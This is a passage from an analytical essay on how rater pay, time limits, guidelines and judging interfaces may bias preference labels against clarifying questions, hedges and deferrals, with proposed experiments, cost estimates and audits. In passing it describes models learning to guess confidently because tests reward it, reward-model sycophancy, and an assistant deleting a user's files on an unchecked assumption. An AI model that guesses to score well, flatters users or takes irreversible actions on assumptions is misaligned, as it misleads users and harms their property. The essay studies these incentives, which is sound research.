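This is the best evidence that raters who mark down deferrals are expressing a common taste. The labels could still be tilted, however, because that depends on what people would choose once they knew the outcome. Someone who follows invented tax advice may feel satisfied until they are fined. A satisfaction score has no penalty for relying on a wrong answer, unlike the trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran. The refusals in the experiment, such as "I'm unable to answer that question", were also unusually bare and offered less than a reply that names a better source.

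People who experience the whole exchange are more positive about clarifying questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied people with health questions of their own. In a first round of interviews, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns over one that answered first and asked afterwards. One compared it to talking to a doctor.

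In a larger, blinded study, 130 people used both a question-asking assistant and an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for at least three minutes each. They preferred the question-asking assistant for helpfulness, relevance and fit with their situation, but were neutral about which was more efficient and which they would choose next time. The question-asking assistant showed its best answer so far in a side panel while it asked, so people didn't have to forgo an answer to get a question. The result supports asking questions, but it doesn't show that people would prefer a question alone to an answer alone.

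Health may be a favourable case for an assistant that asks questions, because people with a worrying symptom expect to be asked about it. Conversations about the causes of symptoms were the ones that grew longer with such an assistant. Sayres and colleagues also question whether raters in general, who judge conversations afterwards, want the same things as the people who needed the answers.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues offers evidence about pay, although it wasn't designed to study it. Participants earned £3 and a £0.20 bonus for careful work whether or not the assistant asked them anything, so those who answered two clarifying questions for each recommendation did extra work for no extra pay. They still rated their satisfaction 5.3 out of 7, against 4.9 for those who weren't asked anything, and only 17% agreed that answering the questions took extra effort. They also made fewer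 requests to change a recommendation to suit their tastes, so the questions helped somewhat.

People evidently don't mind answering some questions without extra pay. But each question here took one click, and participants rated a single assistant without seeing a competing reply that skipped the questions. A preference rater with 300 more comparisons to finish may be less patient.

### Were the rejected questions and hedges any good?

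The researchers in that experiment generated three candidate questions for each decision and showed participants only the one that two of the researchers rated highest. Participants gave these questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Raters of ordinary model output see questions that no one has screened this way.

*Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies assistants for programmers, describes two kinds of unhelpful question. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the assistant little useful information. "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might produce useful information, but most users couldn't answer it. A careful, well-paid rater would be right to reject both. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research on search engines in which good clarifying questions improved people's searches and bad ones hindered them.

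The placement of an assistant's questions also matters, because raters can't give credit for a question they didn't see. When Sayres and colleagues tested an assistant that put its questions inside or after long answers, only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

Hedged replies are also wrong more often. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Suppose a rater sees one of each, can't check either, and knows that exactly one is right. If those error rates applied independently to the two replies, the unhedged one would be right about 73% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because models hedge more on hard questions and both replies in a preference pair answer the same question. Still, some of the raters' preference for unhedged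 replies may be sound guesswork.

But it is a poor rule for training. Three-quarters of the wrong answers in that study already had no hedge, so an assistant that learned to stop hedging would give even fewer warnings that an answer might be wrong.

Raters also can't choose a reply that no model wrote. An assistant unsure which sport a user means could say, "Assuming you mean soccer, it's Ronaldo," which answers the question and reveals the guess. But of 471 attempted answers to prompts that left out something essential, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the gap before answering. If candidate replies are usually either a bare guess or a bare question, the assistant can't learn this compromise from preference labels, however much time and pay the raters get.

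Rater guidelines probably also explain part of the lean toward immediate answers, though the evidence is stronger for hedging than for asking questions. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility, and InstructGPT hedged too much. Anthropic's guidance also favoured honest doubt, and Ramnath and colleagues found that the chosen replies in Anthropic's helpfulness data often recognised the assistant's limits better than the rejected ones. Both results would be expected if the wording of guidelines affects how raters label replies. Neither project compared raters given different wording, so the size of the effect is unknown.

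### Tests that reward guessing

An assistant could learn to guess even if every preference label were perfect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom the paper lists as working at or with OpenAI, blame the tests developers use to measure progress. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", a hedged answer that leaves out doubtful details, and a request for clarification.

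Under this scoring, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Guessing never scores worse on average, and it scores better whenever there is some chance of being right. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

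They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, a model would lose a point on average by answering, so it should respond "I don't know." At 95%, it would gain half a point on average.

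The arithmetic of the incentive is hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure how much guessing the incentive has caused. Tests influence a model only if developers train it to do well on them or pick the version that scores highest. Rewards assigned by a program during training can create the same incentive more directly. For example, a model rewarded only when its code passes tests gets nothing for asking a sensible question about what the code should do.

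Test scoring also can't explain why people's labels lean against hedges, because it affects the model and not the rater. But it could lead an assistant to answer too readily, so developers who see that behaviour can't assume that raters taught it. Paying raters more might change the labels without changing the assistant much.

The argument fits deferrals better than clarifying questions. Kalai and colleagues assume that a reply is right or wrong given the prompt alone. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't cover a user who asks about phones but means landlines, the kind of case where a clarifying question would help most.

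### Could strain, not haste, change what raters reward?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest another cause related to working conditions. Raters under sustained psychological strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. A model trained on their labels would comfort distressed users quickly, hedge less, and ask fewer questions in proportion to the reassurance it gives.

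They haven't yet tested this hypothesis, but it predicts a different pattern from haste. Strain should affect conversations about grief or loneliness and have little effect on factual requests, whereas haste should do the most damage when a reply takes long to check, such as one that makes a legal claim or gives a medicine dose.

The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to disturbing material. Testing it requires records that only developers and labelling firms have. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable through a rater's shift, after allowing for changes in topics, models and guidelines.

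The planned pilot study would compare three public versions of Tulu 3, from successive stages of training, on 200 prompts with five replies to each. It would test whether the proposed measures of comfort, hedging and questioning are reliable. Even a clear difference between the versions couldn't be traced to the raters' state of mind, because the training data and methods also changed from stage to stage.

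### An experiment that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would have raters judge the same preference pairs, each containing a clarifying question and an immediate answer, under different conditions. The conditions would vary in pay (per item or hourly), time limit (present or absent), and judging format (single-turn or double-turn). Researchers would randomly assign raters to the eight combinations because people who choose piecework may differ from those who choose hourly work.

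Several details could spoil the comparison:

- Average hourly earnings should be the same under both forms of pay, as Mao and colleagues tried to arrange for their planet-finding task. Otherwise the experiment would mix the form of pay with the amount.
- Double-turn judging involves more reading. Its per-item fee and time limit should rise in proportion, or it will look worse only because raters had to rush.
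- The pairs should include both good and poor questions, to test whether raters reject questions in general or only the bad ones.
- Some requests should be perfectly clear. If hourly raters choose more questions on those as well, they have become fonder of questions, not better at judging them.

The experiment also needs a way to determine which choice is right. For each request, the researchers could recruit several people who might have made it and ask what they meant. These users would follow both conversations to the end, and the researchers would record which one each user preferred. In the double-turn arms, each rater would see the continuation for one of these users, chosen at random. If 40% of users meant American football, about 40% of raters would see a conversation in which the soccer answer was useless.

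Suppose raters paid per item choose the question on 40% of the ambiguous requests, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 45% under hourly pay. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number of independent judgements per arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.40)² ≈ 1,530

Hiring 1,530 people for one judgement each would be wasteful. But 20 judgements from one person provide less information than 20 from different people, because someone who dislikes questions will tend to reject them every time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each arm needs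 about 2,980 judgements, or 150 raters.

The same formula shows why the researchers should randomise individual raters rather than whole teams. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, and their labels carry only as much information as about 48 independent ones. If one office received hourly pay and another piece rates, the researchers could mistake a difference between offices for an effect of pay.

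Comparing any two of the eight arms with this precision would take 1,200 raters and 24,000 judgements of ambiguous requests. If each rater also judged ten clear requests and averaged two minutes per pair, wages at $15 an hour would total about $18,000, which is small compared with what developers spend on labels. Recruiting users to set the standard would cost extra.

A cheaper version would measure only each feature's average effect. Half of the raters would be on hourly pay, whatever their time limit or screen, so the researchers could compare the two halves. About 300 raters would be enough for this, but too few to show reliably whether the features compound one another, for instance whether a time limit does more harm to raters who can't see the next turn. Detecting a five-point difference of that kind takes four times as many raters, which brings the total back to 1,200.

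The results would distinguish between most of the explanations. If hourly pay or extra time moved raters closer to the informed users' choices, working conditions would be part of the cause. If only double-turn judging had that effect, paying raters differently would be unlikely to help. If raters rejected poor questions in every arm and accepted good ones, the developer should improve the candidate replies. If informed users themselves preferred the immediate answers, those labels would not be tilted. Researchers could add guideline wording as a fourth feature by giving half the raters in each arm a version that explicitly credits useful questions.

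An experiment that finds no difference may have missed a small effect that matters. Strong training can turn a lean of two percentage points into a large change in behaviour, and an experiment designed to detect five points would usually miss a lean that small. Detecting a rise from 40% to 42% takes about 9,500 independent judgements per arm, or about 18,500 if each rater makes 20.

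## Which changes to pay, instructions and interface would help?

No published trial appears to show that changing pay, instructions or the interface reduces a tilt toward immediate answers in human preference labels. But some changes have worked on related tasks, and several are cheap enough for developers to try on weak evidence, without waiting for such a trial.

### Paying for time and for checked work

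Hourly pay may improve accuracy, as per-minute pay did in the planet-finding experiment, but it costs more. At 8 cents a minute and 34.65 seconds a graph, each graph cost about 4.6 cents, 40% more than the per-item fee of 3.31 cents. If preference raters responded the same way, 10,000 comparisons that cost $5,000 at 50 cents each would cost about $7,000 with hourly pay. Raters would still rush if they had quotas, and some would dawdle if nobody checked their pace.

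A developer who wants to keep per-item fees can base them on how long each kind of comparison takes. A pilot group on hourly pay judges a sample of each kind, and the developer multiplies the average time by the target wage to set the fee. At $15 an hour, a 90-second comparison would pay 37.5 cents and a four-minute one $1. Raters would have less reason to skip difficult requests, though they would still earn more by rushing each one. The pilot group needs hourly pay because raters paid per item already hurry, and recalculating the fee from their times will lower it with every round.

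The target wage should also cover unpaid time. Díaz and colleagues cite 18 unpaid minutes per paid hour. At that rate, a worker needs $19.50 per paid hour to average $15 over all hours worked.

Bonuses for accuracy helped proofreaders, but a developer can offer them only on golden comparisons, where the right choice is known. If the immediate answer is right in 95 of 100 golden comparisons, a rater can collect nearly every bonus by always picking it. In a better set, questions, hedges and deferrals would be the right choice in some comparisons and the wrong one in others. Adding 500 golden comparisons to a batch of 10,000 costs $250 at 50 cents each, plus the bonuses and the cost of establishing the right choices.

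### Why a bonus for agreement can backfire

Rewarding raters for agreeing with one another costs less than rewarding them for correct answers, because nobody has to establish which answer is right. But it can strengthen a bias that raters already share.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the immediate answer and 40 prefer the clarifying question, and each earns 20 cents for matching another rater picked at random. A rater who prefers the question can expect about 8 cents for choosing it and 12 cents for choosing the answer. If ten of the 40 switch, the answer's share rises to 70%, and the expected payments become 6 and 14 cents. Switching now gains a rater 8 cents instead of 4, so more of them may switch. The score gap that a reward model would learn also roughly doubles, from 0.41 to 0.85. A majority in favour of questions would grow in the same way.

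These figures only describe the incentive, and no published experiment seems to have tested its effect on preference labels. Díaz and colleagues report that crowdworkers given an ambiguous task tend to judge as they think the requester would, even without a bonus. A bonus for agreement would give them another reason to set their own view aside. Filtering labels by agreement, as Wang and colleagues did, creates the same incentive only if raters' pay or place on the project depends on it.

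### What developers' published rules say about asking

If raters would otherwise guess what the developer wants, the developer could tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on when their assistants should ask clarifying questions, although these describe the assistant's behaviour and aren't instructions to raters.

The headings in OpenAI's Model Spec suggest a gradual shift from asking questions toward stating assumptions. The 2024 heading was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the blogger thezvi. In the next major version, it became "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. By October 2025, OpenAI had added "Consider uncertainty" to the start of the heading.

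Under the October 2025 rule, the assistant first looks for missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. It then weighs how harmful a wrong assumption would be against how inconvenient a question would be. Unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the task is too unclear, it "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help.

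OpenAI's examples treat two similar questions differently. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota breaks the rule. But when a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the assistant should ask which team, and guessing San Francisco without any context breaks the rule. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may be because several famous teams share the name, or because the faulty reply about San Francisco didn't invite a correction. Two raters who had read both examples could still reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should ask for clarification when a user wants to know who the highest-paid football player is.

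On uncertainty, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A rater has to check the facts to apply this ranking, because a hedged answer ranks above no answer only if it is right. OpenAI also suggests a rule of thumb that needs less checking, that a model should express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does.

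In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic tells its Claude models to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also rejects watered-down, "hedge-everything" help and says that being unhelpful is never trivially safe.

Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its rules partly a target and acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with them. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the text-only rules, with another model as the grader. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures combine results on everything from safety to tone, so a model could score well and still ask questions at the wrong times.

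### Does changing the instructions change the labels?

The rater guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference favour clarifying questions more than most do. Wang and colleagues told raters to assume that the conversation may continue, and said that a clarifying question is sometimes the best reply. When a request is ambiguous, raters should generally prefer the reply that addresses the ambiguity.

Other parts of the same guidelines favor immediate answers. Raters tick a box if "Key information is missing", which is true of almost any clarifying question. They are also not allowed to fault a reply for ignoring an ambiguity if it follows a natural reading of the request, as an answer about Ronaldo would for a rater in London.

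There is little evidence that the wording of instructions changes raters' labels. Apart from InstructGPT's excessive hedging, one clue comes from HelpSteer3-Preference, where raters supplied by Scale AI gave stronger preferences than those supplied by another firm, Translated. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more firmly. But Translated's raters handled the multilingual requests, which may also have been easier, so training may not explain the difference. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned raters different guidance about questions and compared their choices.

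Longer instructions can also confuse raters. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked MTurk workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Early versions of the task defined each category in detail and gave examples. Workers found this frustrating and became less sure how to classify pages, so the researchers switched to short instructions.

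A short clause on questions, hedges and deferrals could read:

> Assume the conversation can continue, and choose the reply that would leave the user better off at the end of it. Prefer a clarifying question when the likely meanings need different replies and a wrong guess would cause problems or be hard to notice. For example, if a user with two subscriptions writes "Cancel my subscription", the reply should ask which one. Prefer a hedged answer when it is probably right but the user should check before relying on it, such as "I think the last bus leaves at 11:40, but the timetable may have changed." Prefer a deferral when a wrong answer could do serious harm and someone else can settle the matter. For example, if a user asks whether to stop a prescribed medicine because of a rash, the reply should tell them to call their doctor or pharmacist today. Otherwise, prefer a direct answer that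 states any guess it depends on. Mark down a question if no likely answer to it would change the reply. For example, if a user asks "What's the capital of Georgia?", prefer "Tbilisi, or Atlanta if you mean the US state" to "Which Georgia?"

The first sentence is meant to get raters to look past the next reply, and the last paragraph is meant to keep them from rewarding every question. The wording is untested. It takes about a minute to read, so paying 300 raters $15 an hour to read it would cost about $75. The main danger is that hurried raters will remember it as "pick the question". Golden comparisons that include pointless questions would show whether this is happening.

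### What would it cost to show the next turn?

Designers can tell raters to imagine the rest of the conversation, but double-turn judging shows it to them. In tests with simulated users, labels based on what happened next selected better questions than labels based on the question alone.

The cost depends mainly on the extra minutes. Suppose a single-turn comparison takes two minutes. In the double-turn version, the rater also spends 30 seconds in total writing responses to the two replies, a minute reading the assistant's next message in both conversations, and 30 seconds reconsidering, so the comparison takes four minutes. Suppose also that 15% of pairs contain a clarifying question. The table shows wages for 10,000 pairs at $15 an hour, before any platform fees.

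| Method | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn judging for every pair | 333 | $5,000 |
| Double-turn judging for every pair | 667 | $10,000 |
| Double-turn judging only for pairs with a clarifying question | 383 | $5,750 |
| The same, with five raters for each of those pairs | 783 | $11,750 |

If the extra exchange took four minutes instead of two, using double-turn judging on all pairs would cost $15,000 in total. Using it only on the selected pairs would bring the total to $6,500, which still adds less than a third to the bill.

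Having five raters judge an ambiguous prompt is useful because each can play a user who meant something different by it. The developer should assign these meanings, because the raters may otherwise all choose the same one. Five Londoners, for example, may all take "football" to mean soccer. The conversation should also continue after both the clarifying question and the immediate answer, so that the user can correct the answer if it is wrong.

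A language model could play the user for much less money, but simulated users tend to be more patient and cooperative than real ones. Double-turn judging also does little to help raters judge hedges and deferrals, whose value often depends on facts outside the conversation. Giving raters a search engine and time to use it would help more in those cases.

### Ties, doubts and written reasons

A rater who can't choose between two replies may need an "unsure" button, but Kutlu and colleagues left out a neutral option because it would give judges an "easy-out". The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference let raters reject both replies as invalid but not declare a tie. When raters' opposing preferences averaged out to a tie, Wang and colleagues released the comparison but didn't use it to train their reward models.

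One compromise is to make unsure raters say why they are unsure. They could choose between "equally good", "depends what the user meant" and "I can't check this", at the same pay as any other label. Pairs marked "depends what the user meant" could go to double-turn judging, and pairs marked "I can't check this" could go to someone with the right expertise. A rater who chooses these options on golden comparisons with obvious answers is probably avoiding work.

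The developer also has to keep the ties in the training data. Suppose 30 raters prefer the immediate answer, 20 prefer the question and 50 call it a tie. Dropping the ties gives the answer 60% of the labels. Counting each tie as half a vote for each reply lowers that to 55% and halves the learned score gap from 0.41 to 0.20.

Asking raters for a written reason may be the best-tested interface change, although the main evidence comes from judgements of search results. Kutlu and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 700 web pages, with and without requiring workers to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. Individual judgements matched expert labels 65% of the time without the requirement and 80% with it. The researchers got this gain without reading the copied sentences, so having to find them apparently made workers judge more carefully.

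Experienced workers, who had done at least 20 tasks, averaged 29 seconds with the requirement and 27 without. They made up only 8% of the workforce but did about half the work, and even they took longer over their first several tasks. At $15 an hour, two extra seconds on each of 10,000 comparisons would cost about $83. Both versions of the task paid 5 cents, so some workers may have avoided the more demanding one or rushed through it.

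Preference raters would probably need more than two seconds, because the case for a clarifying question depends on something the user hasn't said yet, while a relevant sentence is already on the page. Wang and colleagues required raters to write 10 to 50 words of their own. Typing 30 words at 40 words a minute takes 45 seconds, or $1,875 in pay for 10,000 comparisons. Marking supporting phrases doubled the annotation time in an earlier study of film reviews that Kutlu and colleagues cite.

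They also cite an experiment in which written justifications generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels improved it further. That is a good argument against paying for justifications when raters' errors are random. When raters lean the same way, justifications could still be the better use of the money if writing them makes raters notice a second meaning.

A badly designed reason box could itself tilt the data. Kutlu and colleagues considered requiring a reason only for pages that workers judged relevant, but worried that workers would then choose "not relevant" to save effort. Raters should therefore have to give equally long reasons for either choice. "It answers the question" is also easier to write than an argument about what might happen next, so the box could include the question "What else might the user have meant?"

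### Balancing the replies and auditing the labels

Better judging can't help if the data contains few responses that ask a good question or defer. Wang and colleagues told raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and requests that needed recent information or internet access. There are good reasons to keep some of these out of a public dataset, but they are also the requests for which "ask a pharmacist" or "I can't look that up" is most often the right response. A reward model trained on the remaining requests has little chance to learn the value of deferring.

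A developer could generate four replies to each ambiguous request: a specific question, a vague question, an answer that leaves its assumption unstated and an answer that states it. These make six pairs, so 1,000 requests would cost $3,000 at 50 cents a pair. The same mix of models should write all four kinds of reply. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular models, so if one model wrote all the questions, the reward model might learn to recognise that model's style instead of a good question.

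An audit can then show whether the labels lean, and where:

1. Find the mixed pairs, in which one reply only asks a clarifying question and the other answers immediately. Software can do the first pass, but a person should check a sample.
2. Have someone who can't see the labels sort the requests into clear and ambiguous.
3. Count how often raters chose the question in each group.
4. Collect double-turn judgements on the same pairs, with each rater playing a user whose meaning the developer has assigned.
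5. Compare the two sets of choices, then break the original labels down by form of pay and time spent.

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains 600 mixed ones, with these invented results:

| Requests | Mixed pairs | Question chosen, original labels | Question chosen, double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 60 (15%) | 52 (13%) |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 80 (40%) | 116 (58%) |
| All | 600 | 140 (23%) | 168 (28%) |

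The original raters chose the question in only 23% of mixed pairs. Most of this preference for immediate answers is justified, because two-thirds of the requests were clear and the double-turn raters rejected questions on those too. The tilt is on the ambiguous requests, where the original raters chose the question 18 percentage points less often than the double-turn raters. If the two sets of labels are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 10 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two-point difference on clear requests is well within its margin of error.

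This audit would cost about $750, assuming $1 per double-turn judgement and one minute to sort each request. The same method works for hedges and deferrals if raters check the facts in step 4 instead of continuing the conversation.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend further checks on whether the labels mean anything. A developer can show raters some pairs again in a later session, reword others without changing their meaning, and randomise which reply comes first. If raters contradict themselves about content that gives no basis for a preference, the researchers suggest excluding those labels or giving them less weight. If a reply could fairly seem either balanced or evasive, they suggest improving how the question is asked.

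The breakdown in step 5 is possible only if the developer has kept the records. Díaz and colleagues offer a framework for documenting how a project worded its task, chose its annotators and selected its platform. Adding the form of pay, the time limit and the seconds spent on each pair would let outsiders repeat the audit.

### Correcting the reward model afterwards

A developer who finds a tilt in old data may not need to buy new labels. Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' penalty on hedges using little labelled data and no retraining, and their method didn't significantly lower accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models.

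It worked for hedging, length and the position of an answer, which Fein and colleagues class as simple biases. It was less effective on biases that depend on context, such as sycophancy. A penalty on clarifying questions may well depend on context too, since the same question can be useful after one request and pointless after another. Removing a general "question" component could raise the scores of both useful and pointless questions. Since some developers overcorrected for length, anyone correcting for questions should repeat the audit afterwards.

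### When should the assistant just answer?

Most of these changes could also produce an assistant that asks or hedges too much. CollabLLM's training made it ask more often about clear requests as well as ambiguous ones. Needless questions can annoy users and can also break software. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for Python code to be translated into JavaScript, with only valid code in the reply. If a program uses that reply directly, a question about which runtime environment to use could make the program fail.

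An answer that states its assumption often avoids both problems. Suppose 100 people ask for the sales tax rate in Rochester, and 60 mean New York and 40 mean Minnesota. If the assistant gives New York's rate without naming the state, 60 people get the right rate. Perhaps half of the others notice the mistake and ask again, and if the second answer is right 90% of the time, 18 of those 20 get the right rate too. In total, 78 people get the right rate, and 20 leave with the wrong one without knowing it.

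If the answer begins "In Rochester, New York", all 40 people who meant another Rochester can see the mistake. Thirty-six of them get the right rate on the second attempt, which brings the total satisfied to 96, and only those 40 need an extra turn. Asking "Which Rochester?" first would satisfy 90 and give all 100 an extra turn.

The advantage of answering with a stated assumption shrinks when the request has many possible meanings or the reply takes a long time to read. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, OpenAI prefers that the assistant ask about tone and shared memories rather than write a generic card. Stating an assumption also doesn't help a user who can't act on it in time, as when the assistant says "I assumed you no longer needed these files" after deleting them.
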